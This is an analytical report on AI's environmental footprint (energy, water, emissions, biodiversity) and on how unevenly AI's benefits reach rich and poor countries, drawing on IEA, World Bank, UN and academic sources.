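Human attention used to limit demand for AI. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a slide presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) observes that today's data centre electricity could generate more simple text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Agents remove that limit because they can keep working when nobody is reading. How much of the planned capacity will go to agents, video or training is unknown, since the companies that publish energy per query have not published a breakdown. That breakdown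 would be more useful than another median figure for energy per query.

### Water

Figures for water per query differ even more than those for energy. Google reports 0.26 millilitres for its median prompt, while Mistral reports 45 millilitres for a reply of about a page, roughly 170 times as much. Most of this gap is probably due to what the companies count. Google includes only the water that cools its data centres, whereas Mistral adds indirect use, such as the water that power plants need. Indirect use can make up most of the total. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took 5.4 million litres, of which 700,000 were used in the data centres themselves.

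The forecast of AI's water use in 2027 that Lehuedé quoted comes from the same study as the GPT-3 estimate. Its full range is 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres withdrawn worldwide, four to six times what Denmark uses in a year. Withdrawal exceeds consumption because power plants return much of the water they take. Microsoft reported withdrawing 6.4 million cubic metres in 2022 for the whole company, less than a six-hundredth of the projection's low end. Microsoft's figure covers only its direct use, while the projection covers direct and indirect use worldwide, but readers often see both described as "AI's water use".

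The volume of water used is also the wrong measure of harm, because a litre matters far more in a place like Newton County than where water is plentiful. The evidence on local harm is still mostly case studies, and Schön and colleagues concede that the harm is hard to quantify beyond them.

Chip factories' water use deserves more attention than it gets. A large factory can use up to 38 million litres a day, well above the 23 million litres (6 million gallons) that the developer in Newton County asked for. TSMC, the biggest chipmaker, withdrew 105 billion litres in 2022. Factories in dry regions such as Taiwan tend to recycle more water, so a shortage can lead to water savings if someone makes the company pay for them.

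Cutting a data center's water use can raise its emissions, because evaporative cooling usually uses less electricity than air conditioning. In a dry region with a clean grid, using more electricity to save water is probably worthwhile, but a carbon target alone would discourage it.

### The claimed savings

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (EJ) of energy by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. In energy-intensive industries, AI that adjusts production processes could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points. On power grids, AI can detect failing equipment early and fit more electricity through existing lines, reducing the need for new ones. Beyond the 13 EJ, AI may help researchers find better materials and industrial processes, but no one can yet reliably quantify those savings.

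Burning natural gas releases about 56 million tonnes of CO2 per exajoule, and burning coal about 95 million. Saving the estimated 13 EJ would therefore avoid around 730 million tonnes if all of it came from gas and 1.2 billion if all of it came from coal. It would avoid less if some of the energy came from wind or nuclear power. Data centres should emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, so companies would have to achieve roughly 30 to 50% of the potential savings to offset these emissions.

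It is uncertain whether they will, because the estimate assumes that they overcome the present barriers to adoption. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest barrier is a lack of digital skills. AI tools also need open electricity data, but policies that make this data open cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes the result as a deployment gap, with technology companies spending billions on data centres while the energy sector struggles to use AI.

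The waste industry shows how savings can shrink between a trial and general use. Engineers who build sorting robots told Schön and colleagues that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby, and one company gave up on a universal model. Some customers compare the robot's cost with that of human sorters and buy it if it pays for itself within two years. If they run it too fast to sort accurately, the recycled material is worse and the environmental benefit falls. Two interviews about one industry can't establish how common these problems are, but estimates of technical potential leave them out.

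Savings are also hard to set against emissions because much of the saving would probably come from fairly small, specialised programs that control a furnace or forecast demand on a grid, while chatbots, video and agents account for much of the growth in electricity use. A steelworks could install a furnace-control program even if nobody built any of these. The savings are a good reason to install AI in steelworks, but they justify a larger general-purpose model only to the extent that the model makes them possible.

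### Rebound and extra oil

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which is called the rebound effect. If a better process should save 10 units of energy but extra use consumes 4 of them, the rebound is 40%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Schön and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, which makes rebound look worse than it is, because a rebound of 40% still leaves most of the saving.

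Rebound can happen directly, when AI makes deliveries faster and cheaper, so customers order more often. It can happen indirectly, when someone saves money on fuel and spends it on a flight. It can also happen across the whole economy, when AI makes companies more productive and their increased output uses more energy.

The assessment calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms of harm but gives examples rather than measured rates. Its clearest industrial case is Meta, whose electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains because the gains encouraged new uses, though some of the growth would have happened anyway. The size of the effect surely depends on the product. Cheaper heating won't lead people to heat an office to 30 degrees, but demand for computing seems to have no obvious ceiling. Rebound is therefore a stronger objection to the hope that efficient chips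 will shrink AI's footprint than to the savings AI might bring in buildings.

The IEA expects economic growth due to AI to raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. Energy demand rises less than the economy does because AI mainly boosts office work in rich countries, and that work uses little energy. But the increase is similar in size to the 3% that AI could save.

AI may also increase the supply of fossil fuels. Schön and colleagues interviewed two academics, a petroleum engineer and a specialist in climate technology policy, who said that oil and gas companies use AI to find deposits, manage reservoirs and raise production. AI also helps these companies detect leaks of methane, a potent greenhouse gas, but the interviewees thought that production was the main purpose. The policy specialist compared AI to fracking, which opened up deposits that companies had been unable to reach.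 She or he also complained that technology companies with climate targets leave out the emissions from services they sell to oil producers.

No one in the assessment estimates this effect in tonnes, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. Burning a barrel of oil releases around 0.43 tonnes of CO2. If AI led to an extra million barrels a day, roughly 1% of world production in a normal year, burning it would release almost 160 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as all data centres emit now. The net effect would be smaller, because some of the new oil would replace oil from elsewhere. Even so, a small change in how one industry uses AI could affect emissions as much as running AI's servers does.

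### Why there is no reliable net figure

By a rough estimate, AI could either lower or raise the world's energy use. If 13 EJ is 3% of that use, then extra demand of 1 to 4% from growth is about 4 to 17 EJ. Data centres are expected to use 950 TWh in 2030, which adds another 3.4 EJ. Subtracting the full 13 EJ of savings gives a range from a net saving of 5 EJ to a net increase of 8 EJ. With only half of the savings, energy use rises across the whole range.

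The sum mixes two years, assumes that the IEA's percentages share a base, and leaves out the oil. It also measures energy rather than emissions, which depend on where the energy comes from. Better data would fix some of this, but a deeper problem is that the terms depend on one another. If companies adopt AI widely, both the savings and the economic growth will be large, so a forecaster can't simply combine the highest savings with the lowest growth. Every term except the data centres' own use also requires a guess about what would have happened without AI. For example, ordinary software might have saved some of the same energy.

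The IEA thinks that energy policies and technologies will affect demand far more than AI-driven growth will. That seems right, because a carbon price or a ban on new coal plants would reduce the harm from both data centres and rebound effects, whatever the net figure turned out to be. The evidence does not show whether AI will be good or bad for the climate overall.

### Whether the harm reinforces itself

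The assessment by Schön and colleagues mainly covers effects that this kind of accounting misses. They define systemic environmental risks as large harms to climate, biodiversity and fresh water that come less from AI's own use of resources than from its integration into industries and infrastructure. They wrote the assessment for a German government-funded research project on systemic and existential risks from AI, so at least one public funder already treats environmental harm as part of that subject.

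They describe these risks at three levels. The lowest is structural conditions: a few companies hold most of the power, regulation is weak, markets reward speed, and outsiders cannot see how systems work or what they consume. These conditions feed mechanisms that amplify risk. The mechanisms include rebound, path dependence (where an early choice makes later alternatives expensive), biased data, climate misinformation, the linking of many critical systems to the same few models, and a habit of treating political problems as technical ones. The top level is the impacts. Some are material, such as pollution and exhausted water supplies. Others are losses of local knowledge, as when farmers come to rely on an app that ignores indigenous crops, or failures that spread from one connected system to the next.

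Schön and colleagues mainly argue that the conditions strengthen one another. Powerful companies lobby against environmental rules, as Schön and colleagues believe happened when negotiators weakened the environmental provisions of the EU's AI Act. Weak rules let companies profit by leaving others to bear the environmental damage. Competition then gives companies a reason to hide the damage, and this secrecy makes everyone else more dependent on them, which adds to their power. Similarly, targeted advertising increases sales to consumers, and the profits pay for better advertising systems. If this is right, a single measure such as more efficient chips will not achieve much. Schön and colleagues therefore recommend compulsory assessments, with independent checks of the results, before companies release large models or build major infrastructure.

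The evidence supports the separate links better than the loops. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol, one author chose the sources, and nearly all were in English. They also conducted six interviews, two for each of three industries, which they say illustrate the framework but do not test it. No one has measured how strongly one link drives the next, so we don't know whether the harm in a loop grows with each round or dies away.

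The cycle in the assessment also takes little account of opposing forces. In the second quarter of 2025, according to the IEA, local opposition and similar concerns blocked or delayed 20 American data centre projects worth $98 billion. Several companies have also become less secretive and begun to publish energy figures, though they choose which ones. The framework is useful as a checklist for assessing a particular project, but much weaker as a prediction that harm will keep growing.

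### A small share that may last

Many people point out in response that AI's emissions are small. Transport alone emits around 8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, about forty times as much as all data centres, and industry and farming also emit far more than data centres do. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes data centres' share of electricity as limited even in 2030. A government with very few staff for climate policy should probably assign them to larger sources of emissions than AI.

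Critics answer that the share is growing quickly. By itself this is a weak argument, since something can grow fast and stay small. Data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the expected growth in the world's electricity demand to 2030. In its latest World Energy Outlook, the IEA expects cooling to drive 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade (Evans, *IEA*, 2026). A stronger argument is that each sector that grows leaves the others with more to cut. Global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025, but the planet is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

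Lock-in is the better argument because a power plant can run for 30 years. To avoid waiting for grid connections, American developers plan to generate electricity on site. Kauf counts 47 GW of such gas projects, some under active development and others only proposed. About a fifth have started clearing land or building. According to the IEA, 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If those plants ran at half capacity on average and released 0.4 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, they would emit 26 to 47 million tonnes a year, or 0.8 to 1.4 billion tonnes over 30 years. These totals exclude methane leaks and the gas plants that utilities build for data centres on the grid.

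This is still only 2 to 3% of one year's global emissions, so even with lock-in, AI is not a leading cause of climate change. Some of the plants may also become backup power once the grid connection arrives. Technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of renewable power and have signed contracts for nuclear plants and batteries. These purchases could help other customers if they bring down costs.

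But early action is worth most, because developers choose a data centre's cooling system, location and often its power supply before they build, and changing any of these later is expensive. A permit condition that takes a regulator a few weeks to write could affect decades of emissions. Such work may be worth the effort even though the whole problem is small. Four-fifths of the planned gas projects have not broken ground, so much of the work would have to happen in the next few years.

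## Biodiversity: harms and uses that are rarely measured

Few people have tried to add up AI's effect on other species. This is much harder than adding up its carbon emissions, because a hectare of cleared land might have held nothing rare or the last population of a frog species.

### How AI reaches other species

The chips, wiring and power equipment in a data centre are made from mined materials, and mining clears habitat, pollutes rivers and brings roads into places that had none. In *Renewable energy production will exacerbate mining threats to biodiversity*, Sonter and colleagues (2020) estimated that mining could influence about 50 million square kilometres, more than a third of the world's land outside Antarctica. This is the area harm could reach, because they included a wide zone around each mine. Of that area, 82% surrounds mines for materials that renewable energy needs. Data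 centres use some of the same materials, especially copper, but Sonter and colleagues did not separate out computing, and no later estimate seems to do so.

AI's share of copper mining is probably small. A common rule of thumb is 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt of data centre capacity. If companies added 20 gigawatts a year, they would need about 540,000 tonnes, or around 2% of annual world consumption. Nobody can estimate how many species that mining affects without knowing which mines supplied the copper, and buyers seldom know.

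Data centres and power lines also take up land directly, though the power supply may take much more. If solar farms supplied all the electricity that AI-focused data centres are expected to use in 2030, they would cover roughly 5,000 square kilometres, about twice the area of Luxembourg, compared with around 48 million square kilometres for farming. But a solar farm in the wrong place can do serious damage, and Gong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Biodiversity Impacts of Renewable Energy*, use satellite images and records of individual sites to study the habitat that such projects destroy. A company that switches from gas to solar power may therefore do less harm to the climate but more to a particular desert. A United Nations University report of June 2026 counts land alongside data centres' energy and water, according to eWeek's *AI Data Centers’ Environmental Footprint Goes Beyond Energy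 Use* (2026), but readers can't tell from an area of land what lived there.

Many data centres are in dry regions, where taking water from a river or spring can leave too little for fish. This harm is also rarely measured, but *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites research on data centres as an emerging threat to freshwater species in the United States.

Researchers have barely begun to measure how noise and light from AI data centres affect wildlife. Neil Carter, who studies sensory pollution at the University of Michigan, says in the National Wildlife Federation's *AI Data Centers* that these sites could be "sensory danger zones", where animals can't carry on their normal lives. He has not studied wildlife near AI data centres, so this is an informed guess. Researchers have estimated the tonnage of electronic waste, but not how many animals or plants it poisons.

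The indirect effects may be the largest. As with oil, AI that finds ore faster may lead companies to open sites they would otherwise have left alone. In farming, AI that raises yields could spare forest by producing the same food on less land, or it could make clearing forest more profitable. The outcome depends on prices and on whether anyone enforces the law. No one has a global estimate of how much AI contributes to either outcome.

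### Counting in species-years

The most direct attempt at a biodiversity footprint for chatbots comes from Shi and Ding (2026), in *BIRDS*. They ran open language models on three kinds of processor and measured the electricity needed for each request. They then multiplied this by the pollution and water use that a kilowatt-hour causes on a given power grid, and converted each kind of pressure into damage to ecosystems:

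damage = sum over all pressures of (amount of the pressure × species-years lost per unit of it)

A species-year is the loss of one species from an area for one year, or of ten species for about five weeks each. It does not count extinctions, because a species can disappear from one valley and survive in the next. In practice, the total is a statistical sum of very small losses over large areas.

Shi and Ding estimate that processing 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day causes about 0.85 species-years of biodiversity loss annually. Google alone reported roughly that daily volume in May 2026. They compare the damage to that of about 94,000 passenger round trips between New York and London, a route that carries millions of people a year.

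The figure of 0.85 species-years is almost certainly far too low for AI as a whole. By Shi and Ding's numbers, a kilowatt-hour used in California does 6.6 ten-billionths of a species-year of damage, so 0.85 species-years corresponds to about 1.3 terawatt-hours. AI-focused data centres used around 150 terawatt-hours in 2025. On California's grid, which is cleaner than the world average, that would do about 100 species-years of damage. The gap is so wide partly because Shi and Ding measured only the processors' electricity, on machines running at their most efficient load, and left out training and agents.

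The estimate is also mostly a carbon footprint expressed in another unit. Over the usual 100-year horizon, warming causes 89% of the damage on the American grid. Over 20 years its share falls to 71%, and acid rain and smog account for nearly all the rest. Shi and Ding do not list mining among the hardware stages, and the four pathways that make up almost the whole total do not include cleared land. The estimate therefore measures very little of the harm specific to wildlife.

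Counting biodiversity can still change a decision about where to build. Of the four places Shi and Ding compare, Norway has the lowest carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour but the highest water consumption, and France has the least overall damage over 100 years. Over 20 or 1,000 years, Norway ranks ahead of France, so a company could cite biodiversity to justify building in either country.

*Beyond Energy* (2026) partly addresses the problem of location by adding the water a data centre consumes on site, multiplied by one factor for local scarcity and another that converts water use into ecosystem damage. A litre therefore counts for more in a dry basin. This is an improvement, but a regional average still can't show whether a particular spring contains a rare fish.

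### What AI does for conservation

AI helps conservationists most clearly by saving them time. *Bridging monitoring gaps in global drylands with big data and collaboration* describes a pilot at the Bajdah Wildlife Reserve with cameras and microphones that could gather up to 600,000 images and 5 terabytes of sound a month. At two seconds an image, one person would need more than 330 hours to view that many. AI filters discard the files with nothing in them, and people check the rest. The filters include BirdNET, which recognises birdsong, and MegaDetector, which finds animals in photographs. Both are small, specialised programs that don't depend on a frontier chatbot.

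Fast alerts matter more when the animal is dangerous. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* (Dertien, Negi and colleagues, 2023) describes cameras with built-in AI that send alerts in real time. A warning about a tiger can keep villagers away from it, and the same cameras can help rangers look for poachers.

Other researchers try to predict where people and animals will clash. *An expanding human footprint drives escalating human–elephant conflict* forecasts a rapid increase in conflict in a part of southern Africa with 290,000 elephants, and finds that land use matters more than climate. This is useful to local planners, who have more control over where settlements go than over the climate. However, the data behind such models need careful interpretation. In a study reported in Mongabay India's *Looking at human-wildlife conflict through a data-first lens*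 (2025), the risk of crop raids rises with distance from protected areas up to 15 km. The researchers attribute this to greater tolerance among the people who live closest to the forest, so the risk map partly reflects people's attitudes. They caution that it isn't a "true" projection of conflict.

The most prominent numbers on this subject are probably wrong. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that AI tools have improved the monitoring of human-wildlife conflict by 65% and predictive accuracy by 47%. It cites *Artificial intelligence-driven solutions for mitigating human–wildlife conflict in biodiversity hotspots*, a narrative review of 105 studies by Ojija, Ogwu and colleagues. The review's abstract states that AI improved monitoring (65%), predictive accuracy (47%) and community engagement (39%), but gives no baseline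 or unit. Most likely, 65% of the studies reported better monitoring, since it is hard to see what an average 39% improvement in community engagement would measure across such different projects. If so, the panel mistook the share of studies reporting an improvement for the size of that improvement.

### Whether better monitoring protects anything

Monitoring, such as using cameras to spot poachers, protects wildlife only if someone acts on it. The best evidence on this comes from forests, where satellites can both detect the threat and measure the outcome.

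In *The impact of near-real-time deforestation alerts across the tropics*, Moffette and colleagues (2021) studied automated deforestation alerts in 22 tropical countries. Where people subscribed to the alerts, the probability of deforestation fell by 18% from earlier levels in Africa, but the study found no such effect in South America or Asia. In an experiment in the Peruvian Amazon, Slough and colleagues (2021) randomly chose Indigenous communities to receive satellite alerts, along with training and payment for patrols. Forest loss fell by about half in the first year and a fifth in the second. The experiment tested the alerts, training and payment together, so the training and payment may have mattered as much as the alerts.

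The evidence is thinner for animals. In one area where elephants had killed twelve people and seriously injured eighteen between 2019 and 2023, no one was killed or seriously injured while an AI warning system was running. That is encouraging, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as elephants taking different routes. The comparison also measures only human safety. Elephants may well benefit too, because people often kill elephants, tigers and lions in retaliation, as Ojija and colleagues explain, but confirming this would require counting the elephants.

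A conservation funder should be wary of paying for another detector when a reserve has too few rangers to answer the alerts it already gets, because hiring another ranger may do more good.

### Three reasons to care, and where they disagree

People who want AI policy to protect nature often have different reasons. Some care about ecosystems because human life depends on them, for example on wetlands that clean water and insects that pollinate crops. Others care about individual animals because they can suffer. Still others think a species has value in itself, so its extinction would be a loss even if it harmed no person and caused no pain.

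These reasons can lead to opposite verdicts on the same project. Suppose rats are eating the eggs of a rare bird on a remote island, and AI cameras make it possible to find and kill every rat. Someone who values species in themselves would consider the project excellent, because it saves a species by killing a few thousand rats. Someone concerned with suffering has to weigh the rats' painful deaths from poison against the suffering of the chicks they would have eaten and of the rats that would otherwise have been born. She might reject the project or ask for a quicker poison. Someone who values ecosystems only because people depend on them would consider the project nearly worthless, because nobody lives on the island and the bird doesn't pollinate any food crops.

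People who value nature for different reasons can also disagree about which site for a data centre would be the worst. One site might drain a wetland that protects a town from floods, another might need a power line that would kill thousands of common birds a year, and a third might dry up the only spring where a certain snail lives.

Measuring biodiversity loss in species-years depends on a judgment about which losses matter, so it can't settle that question. The unit counts an elephant species and a beetle species equally and gives no weight to how many animals suffer or whether people need the species. Anyone who asks the AI safety field to "include biodiversity" should say whether the aim is to prevent extinctions, animal suffering or the loss of species people need.

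### Why the harm drops out of view

Severity scales for AI risks usually count deaths, money lost and violations of rights. On such a scale, a data centre that wipes out the snail scores zero unless someone owned the spring or drank from it. If the water was worth $1 million, the scale records $1 million of damage whether or not the snail died out. At least one survey of experts on AI's harms left out harm to non-humans.

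Even environmental research can leave other species out of its headline figures. *Data centers are so hot their ‘heat island’ effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study that found warming up to 6 miles from data centres and put the number of people affected at 343 million. That figure doesn't include the plants and insects living in the same warmer air.

Harm to biodiversity is rarely measured partly because most species have no regular census, whereas governments have death registers and insurance claims for harm to people and property. A law can still cover environmental harm, as the EU's AI Act does by including serious harm to the environment in its definition of a serious incident. But without baseline surveys, a regulator would struggle to prove that such harm had occurred. Surveying wildlife before construction would be a fairly cheap remedy, and ecologists already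 know how to do it.

### The biodiversity convention and Indigenous demands

Biodiversity negotiators also pay little attention to AI. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main UN treaty on nature, met in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) does not include AI in its list of subjects, and Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), a long account of the outcomes, has no heading for it. A decision on another subject, such as synthetic biology, may still include a passage on AI.

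The convention's clearest link to AI is the Cali Fund, which the parties agreed on at their 2024 conference in Colombia. The fund asks companies that profit from genetic data to help pay for conservation, and the sectors it names include AI services that use such data. It is nearly empty, according to Carbon Brief. Rich countries also missed their target of giving $20 billion a year for nature by 2025. Given these shortfalls, it is understandable that the negotiators spent their two weeks on money.

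Indigenous representatives have been more specific about AI. Experts at the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues in 2026 called on governments to prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining linked to data centres and their energy supply, as reported in Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026). In 2025, the forum recommended that Indigenous peoples take a meaningful part in developing and governing AI, according to the United Nations.

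They aren't asking for less AI everywhere. In Dialogue Earth's *Q&A*, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian activist and former chair of the forum, says that combining herders' own maps with satellite data and predictive AI has helped herders in Chad anticipate drought and protect their migration routes. In the Eco-Business version of the interview, she also says she wants companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent, which means that a community can refuse a project before it starts, with full knowledge of what it involves.

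Such a right would probably matter most in mining. More than 54% of critical mineral projects are on or near Indigenous territories, according to Global Issues' *International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples 2025* (2025). That figure covers minerals for every purpose, so it doesn't show how much of the mining is for AI. A right to refuse wouldn't depend on knowing AI's share, which is a considerable advantage because no one has measured it. But the right would protect wildlife only indirectly, because a community that needs the income may reasonably agree to a mine.

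## Who gains from AI and who is harmed, across rich and poor countries

Researchers have studied AI's effects on people more closely than its effects on wildlife, but mostly in rich countries. The United Nations scientific panel describes a chain of steps that must happen before AI changes incomes or jobs much. Someone has to develop the technology, people need access to it, businesses and public services have to adopt it by building it into their daily work, and its use then has to spread. Poorer countries fall behind at every step, though by very different amounts.

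### Where poorer countries drop out

The gap between countries is widest at the start of the AI supply chain. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe, had 10%. By the panel's count, American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), five American companies will spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual GDP.

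These figures show who controls AI and who profits from selling it, but they show less about who can benefit from using it. A clinic in Dhaka can use a model that someone else built, and developers can adapt open models to local languages for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. The World Bank therefore advises most developing countries to adopt and adapt existing AI before considering building frontier models. That seems right for Ghana, though it leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

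Access to the internet and electricity is less unequal than access to computing power. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 90.1% of people in the Global North use the internet and 98.1% have access to electricity, compared with 65.7% and 88.9% in the South. Some places are much worse off. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lacked regular electricity in 2024 and 68% lacked a consistent internet connection. The World Bank adds that 89% of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text, so a text-based AI tutor would be of little use to most of them even in a school with a good connection.

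AI adoption looks surprisingly even among formal businesses with at least five employees, the only ones the survey covers. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots in their operations, compared with a quarter in the United States. The survey misses the typical business in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where more than half of workers work for themselves.

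### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The company infers these shares from anonymised data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so small gaps between countries mean little.

Microsoft warns that the gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening, from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1, and that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North. Both claims are true in percentage points but not in proportion. In the latest period, use grew by about 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and the South's rate has stayed at 56 or 57% of the North's throughout. Some of the gap comes from unequal internet access. Assuming all AI users are online, roughly 31% of internet users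 in the North and 23% in the South used AI.

Averages for the whole South hide the position of the poorest countries. World Bank figures for ChatGPT show how far behind they are:

| Country group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT, April 2025 | ChatGPT visits per internet user, May 2025 (high-income countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | nearly 25% | 100 |
| Upper-middle income | 5.8% | about 33 |
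| Lower-middle income | 4.7% | about 13 |
| Low income | 0.7% | about 2 |

The figures on visits come from the World Bank's data page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. All the figures are more than a year old and cover a single product. But a lack of internet access can't explain the gap, because both columns exclude people without it.

More than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam (World Bank, *Strengthening AI Foundations*, 2025). Less than 1% came from low-income countries (World Bank, *Small AI, Big Impact*, 2026).

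Use of Anthropic's Claude models follows a similar pattern. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use per person, up from 45%.

Income explains much of the difference in AI use between countries, though perhaps less than Anthropic thinks. Anthropic found that 1% more GDP per person went with 0.7% more use of Claude per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income was not a good predictor among middle-income countries. If he is right, the government of a middle-income country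 can increase adoption without waiting for the country to become rich.

Language is one thing it could work on. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries where most people speak low-resource languages (those with little machine-readable text), such as Malawi and Laos, had lower adoption even after adjusting for income and internet access. Laos has since become one of the fastest-growing markets, with 31% more users in early 2026 than in the first half of 2025. Microsoft attributes the growth in Asia partly to better models in local languages, and cites a test on which models now do nearly as well in 14 other languages as in English. That explanation is plausible for Japan and South Korea but unproven for Laos, because Lao isn't one of the 14. The UN panel reports that the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages isn't narrowing. Both findings can be right if models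 are improving mainly in languages that already have plenty of text.

### Whether AI will widen income gaps

The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones if present patterns of adoption and employment continue. Slower adoption accounts for about two thirds of the difference, but the kind of work people do also matters. Generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. Lower exposure protects workers such as bricklayers from being replaced by a chatbot, but it also means that a chatbot can't do much to make them more productive.

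In the Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises annual potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Both groups grow faster, but developing economies catch up much more slowly. An economy a quarter the size of a rich one would take about 25 years to reach half the rich one's size at the original rates, and about 55 years with AI.

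This scenario is far outside the usual range of forecasts. An extra 2.4 points of growth a year would make advanced economies more than a quarter larger after a decade. The intermediate forecasts the UN panel collected add 5 to 7% over ten years, and the cautious ones put the productivity gain below 1%. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size because it follows from the gap in adoption, which faster adoption in poorer countries would narrow.

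Trade could widen the gap further. Abungu and colleagues feared that AI would undercut countries that grow by selling cheap labour, and some early evidence supports this. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations where AI can easily replace people. But the World Bank also cites studies in which AI increased outsourcing by making the workers more productive, and others that found no effect. A freelance platform is also a poor proxy for Manila's call centres, where clients sign longer contracts.

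Some developing countries are already earning money from the AI boom. They supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. None of these five is a low-income country, so AI could widen the gap between Viet Nam and a poorer country such as Malawi, even if Viet Nam keeps pace with the United States.

### What happened when people tried it

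A trial of AI tutoring in Ghana reported one of the largest gains. Pupils practised mathematics with Rori, a tutor that works by text message on basic phones, for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. The World Bank puts the benefit at nearly a full year of learning, for about five dollars a pupil. The study covered only 11 schools, though, and pupils used Rori on top of their normal lessons, so part of the gain may come from the extra hour of mathematics each week. Even so, five dollars is very little for that result. The programme needed phones, a weak but working network, a slot in the timetable and pupils who could already read.

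A randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye was less encouraging. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than those without AI, and students with a tutor that gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more. But in a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it, apparently because they had relied on the chatbot instead of working through the problems themselves. Students who had used the hint-giving tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI. An education ministry should therefore ignore scores that students earn while using AI.

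In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and found no average effect on performance. Businesses that were already doing well improved by roughly 15 to 20%, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse. The World Bank attributes this gap to stronger owners being better at choosing and applying the advice. If so, a cheaper phone or faster connection would not have helped weaker owners much, though a human mentor might have.

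Medical trials suggest that AI helps most when patients can get treatment afterwards. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The UN panel credits the programme with preventing blindness in thousands of patients, but the AI only reads photographs of patients' eyes, and an existing care network made sure that people with damaged eyes got treatment. In Bangladesh, AI increased the number of patients screened each day for a similar complication by nearly 40%, which would have been much less useful without enough eye doctors to treat them.

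A tool can also fail simply because it is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. One retinopathy program rejected more than 20% of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.

The Kenyan evidence on clinical support is more detailed than most. Jacaranda Health, which runs PROMPTS, a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers, reports that in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities, mothers who used it learned more about health and sought care more often. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an OpenAI tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors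 and 13% fewer treatment errors, after colleagues had coached them to act on its warnings. Fewer errors are valuable, but they are an indirect measure of patients' health, and these clinicians' patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Accuracy figures are more common, but they can mislead. An Indian program that screens for tuberculosis by listening to coughs reportedly flags nine in ten people correctly, but a clinic also needs to know how many healthy people the program sends for tests.

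### Forecasts for farmers

Weather forecasts may be the most promising use of AI for the rural poor, because they cost almost nothing to send to each additional person and can be received on an ordinary phone. A farmer who expects the monsoon on time can buy more seed and fertiliser, while one who expects it late can plant less and save the money. In the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers who received AI forecasts raised their spending by as much as a third, and others saved up to $560 each, though the average effects were smaller. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers.

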